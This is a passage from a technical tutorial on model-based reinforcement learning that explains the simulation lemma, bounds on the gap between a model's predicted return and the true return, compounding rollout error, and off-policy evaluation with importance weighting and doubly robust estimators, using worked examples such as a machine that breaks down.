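where P̂V̂ means the expected value of V̂ after one transition of the model, and so on. Now add and subtract P̂V inside the last bracket, which turns it into (P̂ − P)V + P̂(V̂ − V). The difference V̂ − V has reappeared, one simulated transition later. Substituting the whole expression into itself again and again follows the model's trajectory and produces the weights d̂. If we add and subtract PV̂ instead, the difference reappears one real transition later and the weights are d. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, prove the world-first form this way, with the reward error included, and Jamieson's lecture has the model-first form as a matrix equation. For problems with a fixed number of steps and no discount, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a version that adds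 up a transition error and a reward error at each step.

Setting γ = 0 removes the transition term from both forms. Only the first step counts, so d̂(s,a) and d(s,a) both become ρ(s) π(a|s), where ρ(s) is the frequency of starting in state s. Both forms then reduce to Σ ρ(s) π(a|s) [r̂(s,a) − r(s,a)], which is the bandit formula with states in place of contexts. In the machine example, the gap is then zero, even though the model is as wrong about breakdowns as before.

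The two forms always give the same total, but they can divide it differently between rewards and transitions. Suppose the model also predicts a reward of 0.9 instead of 1 for the running machine. Then Ĵ is 90 and the gap is 39.75. The model-first form splits this gap into −10 from rewards and 49.75 from transitions, while the world-first form splits it into −5.03 from rewards and 44.77 from transitions. The reward errors' share of the gap has no single value, because in a multi-step problem the effect of a wrong reward depends on how often the trajectory returns to it.

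### What the model cannot supply

Neither form lets us calculate the gap from the model alone, because both require knowing where the real environment would go next. Each also requires further information.

In the model-first form, the simulated states are easy to get, since they come from rollouts. But G contains the true value function V, which is unknown, and Yu and colleagues call G "elusive" for this reason. In the world-first form, V̂ comes from the model, but the average is over the states the policy visits in the real environment. Finding those states requires running the policy there, and Luo and colleagues point out that an agent would have to do this again for every policy it considers while optimising.

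Anyone who had the missing quantity would also have little need for the identity. J is the average of V over the starting states, so anyone who knows V can compute J. Someone who had run the policy often enough to learn which states it visits would have seen the rewards along the way and could average them to estimate J. The identity is therefore a poor tool for measuring the gap, but it is useful for showing which errors matter and as a starting point for guarantees, which replace the missing quantity with an available one.

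Luo and colleagues use the real states visited by a recent policy in place of those the new policy would visit. They keep the new policy close to the old one and add a term for the remaining difference. They prove that the true return then never falls from one round to the next, if their family of models includes the true dynamics and each round's optimisation succeeds. The algorithm they tested drops the limit on how far the policy may move, so the theorem does not strictly cover it. Yu and colleagues instead replace V with an upper bound on its size, which leads to a penalty on rewards wherever the model is uncertain. A cruder substitution uses worst-case values everywhere. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) studies how loose the resulting bounds are.

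In a bandit the corresponding problem is much smaller, because each new trial tests the model directly, as with the clinic's new patients. A single step of the real machine is far less informative, because the reward is 1, as predicted, and the next state also matches the prediction 99 times in 100. The workshop has to watch for 299 steps to have a 95% chance of seeing a breakdown. Even then, the return lost to the breakdown depends on all the reward the machine would have earned afterwards.

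### A wrong choice with correct rewards

So far the policy has been fixed. Now suppose the workshop can permanently commit its floor space either to the machine or to a safe job that pays 0.6 at every step. The safe job's return is 60, which the model predicts correctly. The model predicts 100 for the machine, so an agent that plans in the model chooses the machine. The machine's true return is only 50.25, so the agent loses 9.75 by choosing it over the safe job.

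If the choice lasted for a single step, the agent would compare 1 with 0.6 and correctly choose the machine. The reward estimates and the error about breakdowns are the same in both problems, but the one-step problem ends before the error can affect the predicted return.

*The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (Vemula, Song and colleagues, 2023) explains such losses by applying the identity twice, once to the policy the agent chooses, π̂, and once to a better one, π*. As in the bandit, the loss is the predicted return of π* minus that of π̂, plus the gap of π̂, minus the gap of π*. For the workshop this is (60 − 100) + 49.75 − 0 = 9.75. In a bandit both gaps average the reward error over the same visitors, but here each policy visits its own set of states, so a model can be accurate on one policy's states and badly wrong on the other's.

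As with the two headlines, a less accurate model can lead to the better choice. If the machine breaks with probability p per step in a model, its predicted value is 1/(0.01 + 0.99p), which is below 60 when p exceeds about 0.0067. A model with p = 0.02 undervalues the machine by 16.7 but still leads to the safe job. A model with p = 0.006 is more accurate, overvaluing the machine by 12.5, but leads to the loss of 9.75.

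The effect of model errors also depends on where they occur. Vemula and colleagues construct a problem in which the choice made in one state, A, is critical because it can lead to a state with a very large penalty, while all the other states have almost none. One candidate model is wrong only at A, and the other is wrong everywhere except A. The first has the lower ordinary prediction error, but the second is better for planning. This follows from the identity, because G and Ĝ are large only where the predicted and real next states differ greatly in value. Luo and colleagues likewise argue that a model should be trained on differences in value instead of distances between predicted and observed states.

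An error about one state and action can make a whole model useless. In *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model*, Jiang (2018) describes a grid crossed by a row of obstacles with a single gate and a reward on the far side. Running into an obstacle ends the episode. The model is correct except that it has an obstacle in place of the gate. It therefore predicts a return of zero for every policy, and the agent has to try the obstacles one after another, as it would with no model. Jiang proves that in the worst case the number of real episodes needed grows with the number of states, even if the model is wrong about only one state and action.

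Bandits have this difficulty too. A bandit model that underrates the best of a thousand headlines doesn't help the agent find it, and the proof builds on an earlier lower bound for bandits. But the gate example shows that pessimistic errors can be harder to repair than optimistic ones. An agent that is too optimistic about the machine will run it and see it break, whereas one that is too pessimistic about the gate has no reason to go there. Jiang's sufficient condition for avoiding the problem rules out such pessimism about the best return, by requiring the model's best predicted return to stay at least as high as the best true return, however many of the model's errors have been corrected. The agent can then follow the model's best policy, see where the predictions fail, correct those entries and plan again.

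### When wrong transitions do no harm

A wrong transition causes no error in the predicted return if the predicted state has the same value as the true next state. Suppose the machine can break by jamming or by burning out, and the reward is 0 forever after either. A model has the right overall chance of breaking but treats every jam as a burn-out. It predicts the wrong next state whenever the machine jams, but both states have a value of zero, so G is zero and there is no gap.

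Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) build a theory on this observation in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and a given set of value functions if, for every policy and value function in those sets, they give the same total for the reward plus γ times the expected next value. They argue that an agent with limited capacity should look for a model that is value equivalent to the real environment instead of trying to predict every detail of the next state. They also argue that this explains the success of systems such as MuZero, which learned to play board games and Atari games with a model that does not reproduce the board or the screen.

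Whether a model is equivalent to the true one depends on which policies the agent might use. If the workshop learns to clear jams, a jammed machine becomes worth almost as much as a running one, while a burnt-out machine is still worth nothing. The model that mixed up jammed and burnt-out machines was harmless for the old policy but is seriously wrong for the new one. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) cites a theorem that only the true model is equivalent for all policies and all value functions. As the sets of policies and value functions shrink, more models become acceptable.

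Errors can also cancel. If the model had no breakdowns but gave the running machine a reward of 0.5025, it would predict a return of 50.25, which is correct. Talvitie's solution to the garbled explosion would produce this cancellation. It runs the model and the real environment side by side and fits the reward of each simulated state to the real reward at the same step. Its guarantee assumes deterministic transitions and a policy that ignores the state, but we can still calculate the reward it would fit for the machine. In the model the machine always runs, while the real machine's average reward at step t is 0.99^t. The average of these rewards over all steps, weighted by γ^t, is 50.25/100 = 0.5025. With this reward the agent correctly prefers the safe job in the long run. In the one-step problem, it would compare 0.5025 with 0.6 and wrongly reject the machine. The corrected reward makes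 up for the missing breakdowns only over one particular horizon.

When two policies are compared, the errors in their predicted returns can cancel, even if neither prediction is right. Suppose a second machine pays 0.8 per step and breaks as often as the first, and the model again predicts no breakdowns. The predicted returns are 100 and 80 and the true returns are 50.25 and 40.20, so the predicted ranking is correct. The errors don't cancel when the first machine is compared with the safe job, because the safe job's predicted return has no error to offset the machine's 49.75.

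Ariq and Ahmad make this exact by subtracting the identity for one policy from the identity for another. The error in comparing two policies is then the difference between their gaps between predicted and true return, so any error that is the same in all states and for both policies cancels. They tested how often errors cancel using 45 policies for each of two simulated bodies, a running cheetah and a walking figure, over 500 steps. The learned model correctly ordered about 98% of the pairs of cheetah policies and about 90% of the pairs of walker policies, even though its highest predicted return for a walker was 136.5 and the highest true return was 171.0. They had expected the most cancellation between policies saved at different points of one training run, since such policies tend to visit similar states. This was true for the walker, but for the cheetah, errors cancelled slightly less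 in pairs from the same run than in pairs from different runs.

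## How the gap grows with the number of steps

We get the simplest guarantee by replacing every unknown quantity in the identity with its worst possible value. Suppose that the true and predicted rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the predicted reward is never wrong by more than ε_R. Let δ be the largest one-step transition error, where the error is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states (the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions). For the machine, δ is 0.01.

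In the world-first form, each visit contributes a reward error of at most ε_R, plus γĜ. Ĝ is the difference between two averages of V̂, which use the same probabilities except for a share δ. V̂ lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so moving a share δ of the probability changes the average by at most δ/(1−γ). The occupancy sums to 1/(1−γ), which gives

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γδ/(1−γ)²

This is the usual modern statement of the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh's original condition limited the error in each transition probability separately, and later work limited the error in the whole distribution instead. Many texts use the L1 distance, which is twice δ, so their second term has an extra 2 in the denominator.

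The transition term has the higher power of 1/(1−γ) because a wrong reward changes the return by at most ε_R each time the agent collects it, whereas a wrong transition can change every reward that follows. In an episode of H steps without discounting, an error in the first transition can affect H−1 later rewards, an error in the second can affect H−2, and so on, for a total of H(H−1)/2. The bound is then Hε_R + δH(H−1)/2. With 50 steps and ε_R = δ = 0.001, the reward part is 0.05 and the transition part is 1.225. With 100 steps, the reward part doubles to 0.1 and the transition part roughly quadruples to 4.95.

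The bound grows with the square of H only when there is a reward at every step. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* treats tasks with a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end, where the bound is the reward error plus H times the transition error, capped at 1. Transition errors are still multiplied by one more power of H than reward errors. But the largest possible return is 1 in these tasks, compared with H when every step has a reward, so the transition term grows linearly with H as a share of the largest possible return in both kinds of task.

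### Counting lost probability once

At γ = 0.99 the largest possible return is 100. A reward error of 1% can change the predicted return by at most 1. The lemma's upper bound on the gap is 99 for a transition error of 1% and 198 for an error of 2%, although no gap can exceed 100.

Lobel and Parr, in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the excess to how the standard proof adds up errors. At every step, the proof counts another share δ of the probability as misplaced, so the total after t steps is tδ. This total can count the same simulated trajectory more than once, even though it can only go wrong for the first time once. With δ = 0.02 and t = 100, the total is 2, which is twice the maximum possible probability.

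Their own proof tracks the overlap between the simulated and real state distributions. The overlap is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the two probabilities, and it equals 1 minus the total variation distance. The two distributions start out identical, so the overlap begins at 1. At each step, at least 1−δ of the shared probability moves to the same next states in both, so after t steps the overlap is at least (1−δ)^t. For δ = 0.02 and t = 100, this bound is 0.13, so the total variation distance is at most 0.87.

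On the shared part, the expected rewards differ by at most ε_R. On the rest they differ by at most 1. The difference at step t is then at most 1 − (1−ε_R)(1−δ)^t, and discounting and summing over steps gives

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−δ))

The table compares the two bounds at γ = 0.99 with perfect rewards.

| Transition error δ | Simulation lemma | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
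| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.75 |
| 0.02 | 198 | 66.4 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

If the model predicts rewards perfectly, the tight bound equals the old one divided by 1 + γδ/(1−γ). The term γδ/(1−γ) is roughly the expected number of transition errors within one effective horizon. When this number is far below 1, the two bounds nearly agree, and the gap can grow with the square of the effective horizon. When it is far above 1, the gap can be almost as large as the maximum return and can grow only as fast as that return. With δ = 0.01, the largest possible gap is 8% of the maximum return at an effective horizon of 10 steps, 50% at 100 steps and 91% at 1,000.

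Some problems attain this bound, including the machine with its gap of 49.75, so no tighter bound can be derived from ε_R, δ and γ alone. Lobel and Parr use the same example with the model and the real environment swapped, so the model leaves the rewarding state and the real environment stays in it. They explain the result as extra discounting. Discounting by γ has the same effect on the expected return as ending the episode with probability 1−γ at each step, and the transition error raises this probability to 1−γ(1−δ). For the machine, this shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to 50.25.

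Guaranteeing a small gap requires a very accurate model. To ensure a gap of at most 1 at γ = 0.99, a model with perfect rewards may misplace only about 0.0001 of the probability in each prediction. A model with perfect transitions needs rewards accurate only to within 0.01. As in the bandit, the loss from choosing the policy that looks best in the model is at most twice the bound on the gap. With δ = 0.01, this guarantees only that the agent loses no more than 99.5 out of a possible 100.

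Transition errors can also be harder to reduce than reward errors. Timor and colleagues trained networks to predict rewards and transitions from samples of a randomly generated control problem. With N samples, the mean squared error on held-out data fell as N^−0.96 for rewards and N^−0.11 for transitions. At those rates, halving the reward error takes about twice as much data, while halving the transition error takes more than 500 times as much. They note that a reward is one number while a state has many, and that the exact ratio depends on the dimensions and networks they used.

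*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from the tight bound that sharper analysis of the gap cannot help, so progress has to come from changing what the model is trained to predict. This is right if δ is all we know about the transitions. But the bound is tight for problems in which one wrong transition eliminates all future reward, and in many problems the loss is smaller. The model that predicted burn-outs instead of jams had a positive δ but no gap. We can therefore get a smaller bound if we know how far apart the predicted and true states are, as well as whether they differ.

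### Measuring distance instead of probability

Total variation does not measure how far a predicted state is from the true one. Suppose the robot arm will be at 30.0 degrees and a deterministic model predicts 30.1. The predicted and true distributions do not overlap, so δ is 1, and at γ = 0.99 even the tight bound on the gap is 99.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the paper's example, each step adds or subtracts a fixed amount at random, and the model gets that amount slightly wrong. If none of the model's possible outcomes coincide with the true ones, the total variation distance is 1, however small the error. The Wasserstein distance is the difference between the true and modelled amounts.

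How such errors accumulate depends on the Lipschitz constant K, the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. If each prediction adds an error of at most Δ, the error after the next step is at most K times the old error plus Δ. Starting from zero, the error after n steps is at most

Δ(1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1))

Asadi and colleagues proved this for a fixed sequence of actions. K can be the constant of the model or of the environment, whichever is smaller. With a one-step error of 0.01, the bound comes to:

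| K | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

When K is below 1, old errors shrink as fast as the model makes new ones. When K is exactly 1, the errors add up, and when K is above 1, they grow exponentially. The three cases are hard to tell apart after ten steps, so a model's accuracy over short rollouts is a poor guide to its accuracy over long ones.

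Measured errors follow all of these patterns. *SmallWorlds* (2025), a benchmark for world models in simple simulated environments, compared four models on increasingly long rollouts. One model, MoSim, was fairly accurate at first, but its error then grew exponentially. The errors of the other three changed much less with the horizon. On a task with a spinning object, the error fell, probably because the object eventually comes to rest and is then easy to predict.

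However, an upper limit on K can be a poor guide to the actual error. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) studied models that predict the states of 50 connected nodes, such as agents and tools that pass information to each other. Its theory gives an amplification factor per step, which ranged from 8.7 for a chain of nodes to 224.9 for a network in which every node is connected to every other. In the experiments, the fully connected network had the smallest median error of the seven network types after 32 steps, and its error did not grow between steps 4 and 32, even though a factor of 224.9, taken literally, would make any long rollout worthless. The only type that diverged in all three runs had a factor of 24.3.

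### From distance to return

To turn an error in the state into an error in the return, we also need to know how quickly the reward changes with the state and how the policy responds. Timor and colleagues assume deterministic transitions and three Lipschitz constants: L_f for the transitions, L_r for the reward and L_π for the policy. Their full bound on the gap is

ε_R/(1−γ) + γL_r(1+L_π)ε_dyn / [(1−γ)(1−γL_f(1+L_π))]

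where ε_dyn is the largest distance between a predicted and a true next state. The product L_f(1+L_π) takes the place of K, because a displaced state also leads the policy to choose a different action. The bound requires γL_f(1+L_π) < 1, and the case of 1 or more is still open.

The effect of the horizon now depends on the product L_f(1+L_π). Suppose γ = 0.99, L_r(1+L_π) = 1 and ε_dyn = 0.001. The transition term is then 0.91 if the product is 0.9, 9.9 if it is 1, and 990 if it is 1.01. As γ approaches 1, the transition term again grows with the square of the effective horizon if the product is 1, but only linearly, like the reward term, if the product stays below 1.

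One weakness of the condition is that it always treats the policy's reactions as amplifying errors. Suppose the next position is x + a, and the policy steers back toward zero with a = −0.5x. Then L_f = 1 and L_π = 0.5, so the product is 1.5 and the bound does not apply for any γ above 2/3. Yet the policy halves every displacement at each step. If the model is off by 0.01 per step, the simulated and real positions never differ by more than 0.02. Much of control engineering involves designing policies that correct displacements this way, and such systems will look far more fragile than they are if the constants ignore the direction of the correction.

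Timor and colleagues compared the bound with the actual gap in 525 small test problems: 375 linear control problems with quadratic rewards and 150 synthetic problems built to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The bound held in every problem, as expected. The median ratio of the bound to the actual gap was about 65 (29 on the control problems and 286 on the synthetic ones), although in a few cases the gap came within 0.1% of the bound. So the formula identifies quantities that can make the gap large, but it estimates the gap poorly in a typical problem.

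The looseness matters if a developer uses the bound to make decisions. The same paper uses the bound to derive the best way to divide a data budget between transitions and rewards. On 30 linear control problems, the ratio of transition samples to reward samples calculated from the worst-case constants was too high by a median factor of nearly 2,000. In a separate set of problems with nonlinear value functions, replacing the constants with the measured sensitivity of the return to each kind of error gave a ratio that was typically within about 6% of the right one. However, measuring the sensitivities requires evaluating the policy in altered models, which may be impractical for large systems.

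### The dispute over compounding error

Many practitioners regard growing rollout error as the basic defect of learned models. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls "horizon-squared compounding error" a major issue and says it is why some algorithms use rollouts of fewer than ten steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also presents short rollouts as a response to compounding, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists compounding prediction errors among the field's open challenges.

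Claims about the rate of growth are not always consistent. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes small errors as accumulating "multiplicatively" over a rollout, but in the theorem it cites as support, the error grows linearly with the rollout's length. That theorem concerns branched rollouts, which start from recorded real states and last only k steps. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Ramadge, 2020) compares it with the bound for full rollouts by the theorem's authors. In the branched bound, k replaces one factor of γ/(1−γ) in the part due to model error, so that part is about 20 times smaller when k = 5 and γ = 0.99. The remaining terms arise because branched rollouts start from states that an older policy visited.

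In the note that states the identity in its world-first form, Jiang argues that compounding error is not a special weakness of models. He says the error accumulates linearly with the horizon, which is generally the best that a method trained on single transitions can achieve. Model-free methods, which estimate values directly from data without predicting next states, also accumulate errors, because each estimate relies on the estimated value of the next state. For choosing a policy, the error bounds for popular model-free methods grow with the square of the horizon, while the model-based bound grows linearly.

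Jiang's "linear" and the survey's "horizon-squared" describe the same dependence. His formula includes the largest possible return as a separate factor, which is proportional to the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). The gap can therefore grow quadratically with the horizon when measured in rewards, but linearly as a share of the largest possible return.

More importantly, Jiang averages the transition error over the states the policy actually visits, while the simulation lemma uses the largest error in any state. When the rewards are known, the bound becomes γδ̄/(1−γ)², where δ̄ is this average. For the machine, the error of 0.01 applies only in the running state, which makes up 50.25 of the total occupancy of 100. So δ̄ is 0.005025 and the bound is 49.75, which equals the true gap. The simulation lemma gave 99 because it applies the 0.01 error at every step, even after the real machine has broken.

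A model-free learner trained on the same log of 30 steps without a breakdown would make the same error as the model. Every step in the log gives a reward of 1 and returns to the running state, so the learner would settle on V = 1 + 0.99V, which gives V = 100. Both errors come from the missing breakdowns in the log. The model is as accurate as the model-free method here, but its prediction is still wrong by half the predicted return.

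One possible explanation for learned models' bad reputation, Jiang suggests, is that developers often train them with the wrong loss. The theory assumes a model trained to give high probability to the recorded next states. By Pinsker's inequality, δ is at most the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's, so a divergence of 0.0002 guarantees δ ≤ 0.01. Deep reinforcement learning more often uses a deterministic model and minimises the squared distance between predicted and observed states. That distance can be tiny while δ equals 1, as with the arm at 30.1 degrees. It can also be tiny for an image that the real environment never produces, such as Talvitie's garbled explosion, and nothing in the training data limits what the model predicts next from such an image.

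A small distance is enough if V̂ is smooth, so that nearby states have similar predicted values. Jiang gives linear control with quadratic costs as a case where this holds, and where squared error is also the right loss for Gaussian noise. Fan and Ramadge doubt that smoothness is common. A slight push to a robot's leg may leave it standing or make it fall, and these outcomes have very different values even though the states were almost the same a moment earlier. They add that the Lipschitz constant of a value function can be proportional to 1/(1−γ), which would make a bound that looks linear in the horizon quadratic. Their objection concerns the true value function, whereas Jiang's condition applies to the value function in the model, which the developer can at least inspect.

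Jiang proved that the worst-case rate is not specific to learned models. His explanation for their poor record rests on the earlier evidence of "illegal" states, and his note contains no experiment that varies the loss and measures the gap. Other experiments have shown that feeding predictions back into a model reduces accuracy. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) found this even between models matched in architecture, data and training method. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), three robot world models produced images of similar quality early in a rollout, but by step 100 all three of one model's sequences from one set of tasks were severely corrupted. These experiments measure predicted states, so they don't test Jiang's argument, which is about whether a model-free method trained on the same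 data would have estimated the return any better.

Shortening the rollouts does not shorten the task. An agent that stops a rollout after H steps usually adds a learned estimate of the value of all later steps, multiplied by γ^H. At γ = 0.99 that factor is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.37 after 100 and 0.007 after 500. With short rollouts the predicted return therefore depends mainly on the value estimate, which has errors of its own. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, found that these errors can be worse than the model's compounding errors. Their agent learns from a fixed log without any penalty for unfamiliar actions, and with short rollouts it failed because it severely overestimated values. With rollouts that typically ran for 64 to 512 steps, it matched the leading cautious methods over 33 datasets and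 set new records on seven. Ni and colleagues still limit compounding errors by normalising the activations inside the model's network and by ending a rollout once the next-step predictions from an ensemble of models differ too much, so the length of each rollout depends on the states it reaches.

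## What logged data can settle in one-step and multi-step problems

If we could estimate the true return J(π) from past records, we could subtract it from the model's prediction Ĵ(π) to estimate the return gap before running the policy. But the records usually come from a different policy, called the logging policy β. For example, a news site has a log of the headlines its current system showed and wants to know how many clicks a new system would get.

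### Reweighting one-step records

In a contextual bandit, the log contains the right visitors but the wrong mix of headlines. Importance weighting corrects the mix. For each record of a context x, an action a and a reward r, we compute the weight w = π(a|x)/β(a|x), then average w × r over the log. If the new policy would show a headline twice as often as the old one did, each record of that headline counts double. The log contains context x with action a at frequency ρ(x)β(a|x), so with enough records the average approaches

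Σ ρ(x) β(a|x) × [π(a|x)/β(a|x)] × r(x,a) = Σ ρ(x) π(a|x) r(x,a) = J(π)

This estimate uses no reward model, so a model's errors cannot affect it. It needs finite weights, so β must sometimes take every action that π takes. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) calls this a necessary condition for all methods based on importance weights. According to Jiang and Xie (2025) in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, operators of bandit systems often add a little randomness to their choice of actions so that their logs meet this condition.

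A very small logging probability meets the condition but gives a noisy estimate. Suppose the new policy always shows one headline with a true click rate of 5%, and the log covers 100,000 visits. If the old policy showed that headline half the time, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. If the old policy showed it 1% of the time, only about 1,000 records are relevant, each has a weight of 100, and the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points.

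### Using the log to correct a reward model

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combined the weights with a reward model. Let r̂(x,π) be the model's predicted reward in context x, averaged over the actions π might take. The doubly robust estimate is the average over the log of

r̂(x,π) + w × [r − r̂(x,a)]

The first term averages to the model objective Ĵ(π). The second averages to the return gap with its sign reversed, because it takes the differences between real and predicted rewards and weights them to match the action probabilities under π. So in a bandit, we can measure the gap directly from a log with good coverage.

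The doubly robust estimate is right on average if either the reward model or the assumed logging probabilities are right. If both are wrong, its average error is the product of the model's error and the relative error in the weights. Suppose the model overestimates a headline's 5% click rate by two percentage points, and the site overestimates the logging probability by enough to make the weights 10% too small. On average, importance weighting alone is then off by 0.5 points, and the doubly robust estimate is off by 0.2.

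The model reduces the variance more when the reward is more predictable. For the headline that the old policy showed 1% of the time, even a perfect model would reduce the variance by only about 5%, because most of it comes from randomness in the clicks. If the reward were instead a reader's rating, with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a perfect model would reduce the variance by a factor of about 50. A model that was wrong by 0.1 would still reduce it by a factor of about 25.

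Dudík and colleagues tested the method on nine classification datasets, which they turned into bandits by revealing, for each example, only whether one randomly chosen label was correct. The linear reward model alone had a large bias. Importance weighting and the doubly robust estimate had almost none, and the doubly robust estimate had the lower variance of the two.

### Twenty steps instead of one

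In an MDP, the probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel when we divide one trajectory probability by the other. The weight is therefore the product of the action ratios π(a|s)/β(a|s) over all steps, and we can compute it without knowing the transition probabilities.

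This product is usually too variable to be useful. Suppose the target policy always takes one particular action in each state, and the logging policy takes that action half the time. In a one-step problem, half the records match the target policy, each with a weight of 2. In a 20-step problem, a trajectory matches only if all 20 actions do, which happens on average once in 2^20 (1,048,576) trajectories. A log of a million trajectories has a 39% chance of containing no match, and the estimate is then 0 regardless of the policy's true return.

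We can do somewhat better by weighting each reward only by the ratios up to its own step, since later actions cannot affect it. The first reward then uses half the log and the second a quarter, but the last can still use only the logged sequences that match at every step. The product of the ratios also stays manageable if the two policies are very similar. If no ratio exceeds 1.05, the largest possible weight after 20 steps is 2.65. Jiang and Xie point out that needing such similarity restricts the method to policies very close to the one that produced the log.

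Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, applied the bandit correction at every step. Let Q̂(s,a) be an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, and let V̂(s) be its average over π's actions in s. A learned model can supply both. Starting from zero after the last step of a logged trajectory and working backwards, we compute

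D_t = V̂(s_t) + w_t × [r_t + γ D_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t)]

where w_t is the action ratio at step t alone. The average of D_0 over the log is the estimate of J(π). Each step is treated as a bandit whose "reward" is the immediate reward plus the estimated return from the next step on. The result is right on average however bad Q̂ is, if the logging probabilities are known. The log must also be separate from the data used to fit Q̂ or choose π, for the same reason that the clinic needed new patients.

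An accurate Q̂ removes the noise from the logging policy's choice of actions, but not the noise from random transitions and rewards. Jiang and Li proved that some of this remaining noise is unavoidable when nothing is known about which histories lead to the same state. For any unbiased estimate in the 20-step example, the variance from randomness that enters after k actions is multiplied by 2^k, which is about a million after the last action.

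The method still helped in practice. On Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak engine has to get a car up a hill, Jiang and Li used 5,000 trajectories of 100 steps with random actions. For all four target policies, the doubly robust estimate with the best split of the data was more accurate than importance weighting with all the data. They also used a dataset of messages to potential charity donors. It had no true returns for the new policies, so they fitted a simulator to the data and treated the simulator's returns as the truth. This test therefore shows only how well the estimates matched a learned model.

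### Coverage of actions and coverage of states

Whole-trajectory weighting wastes data because it doesn't use the fact that different trajectories pass through the same states. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with a problem that has one state and two actions, A and B, which the logging policy chooses at random. A log of 1,000 twenty-step trajectories contains about 10,000 rewards for each action. To evaluate a policy that always takes A, we can average the rewards for A and multiply by 20. Whole-trajectory weighting gives nonzero weight only to trajectories that contain A at every step, and there is a 99.9% chance that the log has none.

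To use the data this way in general, we weight each record by how often π visits its state and action, relative to how often the log contains them. With both occupancies on the same scale, this ratio has two factors:

d(s,a)/d_β(s,a) = [d(s)/d_β(s)] × [π(a|s)/β(a|s)]

In a bandit, the first factor is ρ(x)/ρ(x), which is always 1, so coverage depends only on whether the log contains the actions the new policy would take. In an MDP, the policy also affects which states occur, so a log can contain many examples of every action but lack the states where the new policy would take them.

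Suppose a machine has a normal speed and a high speed, and each job lasts 20 steps. The logging policy picks a speed at random at each step, and a completed job earns a reward of 1. We want to evaluate the policy of always running at high speed. Either the machine can run this way without damage, or 20 high-speed steps in a row burn it out and the job earns nothing. A log of 1,000 jobs has a 99.9% chance of containing no job run entirely at high speed. Such a log gives no evidence about which possibility is true, so no estimator can use it to determine whether the true return is 1 or 0, even though it contains about 10,000 high-speed steps and no single action ratio exceeds 2. The log lacks coverage of the states that the target policy visits late in a job. That policy always reaches the last step after 19 high-speed steps, while the logging policy does so in one of every 524,288 jobs on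 average.

A learned model would still produce a prediction by extrapolating from shorter runs at high speed. That prediction might be right, but we can't check it against the log.

### Reweighting by occupancy

The action ratio is easy to compute, but the state ratio depends on the unknown transitions. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) gives a way to estimate the state ratio from the log. In the long run, a policy enters each state as often as it leaves it, so if the weights are correct, the records that end in a state have the same total weight as the records that start there. The method searches for weights that minimize the largest imbalance. With discounting, it also has to count the episodes that begin in each state. The theory assumes that the logging policy visits every state.

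In their example, the states form a circle. The logging policy moves clockwise with a fixed probability, say 0.9, and the target policy moves anticlockwise with the same probability. The product of 20 action ratios can then be as large as 9^20, or about 10^19. But both policies visit every state equally often in the long run, so the state ratio is 1 everywhere and no record needs a weight above 9.

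Occupancy weights also make the world-first form of the return gap measurable. The obstacle was that finding the states π really visits seemed to require running it. With the model's own Q̂ and V̂, a logged transition from s to s′ gives

Q̂(s,a) − r − γV̂(s′)

which on average equals the combined reward and transition error at that state and action. Weighting these values by the occupancy ratio and multiplying by 1/(1−γ) gives an estimate of the gap. For the machine that the model expects never to break, a transition that leaves it running gives 100 − 1 − 99 = 0, and one that breaks it gives 100 − 1 − 0 = 99. With breakdowns in 1% of running steps, the average error is 0.99 per running step, and over an occupancy of 50.25 this gives the correct gap of 49.75. The original log of 30 steps without a breakdown would give a gap of zero, so the log that misled the model cannot reveal its mistake.

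All this requires the records to describe the state fully. If they omit something that affects the future, we may have to treat the whole history as the state. Jiang and Xie note that the occupancy ratio then becomes the product of action ratios again.

### What a learned model needs from the log

A learned model has no explicit weights, but it needs the same coverage. Let C be the largest ratio between the share of visits that π makes to a state and action and their share of the log. Let δ_log be the root-mean-square transition error of the model over the log. If the rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, the world-first form gives

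|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ γ √C δ_log / (1−γ)²

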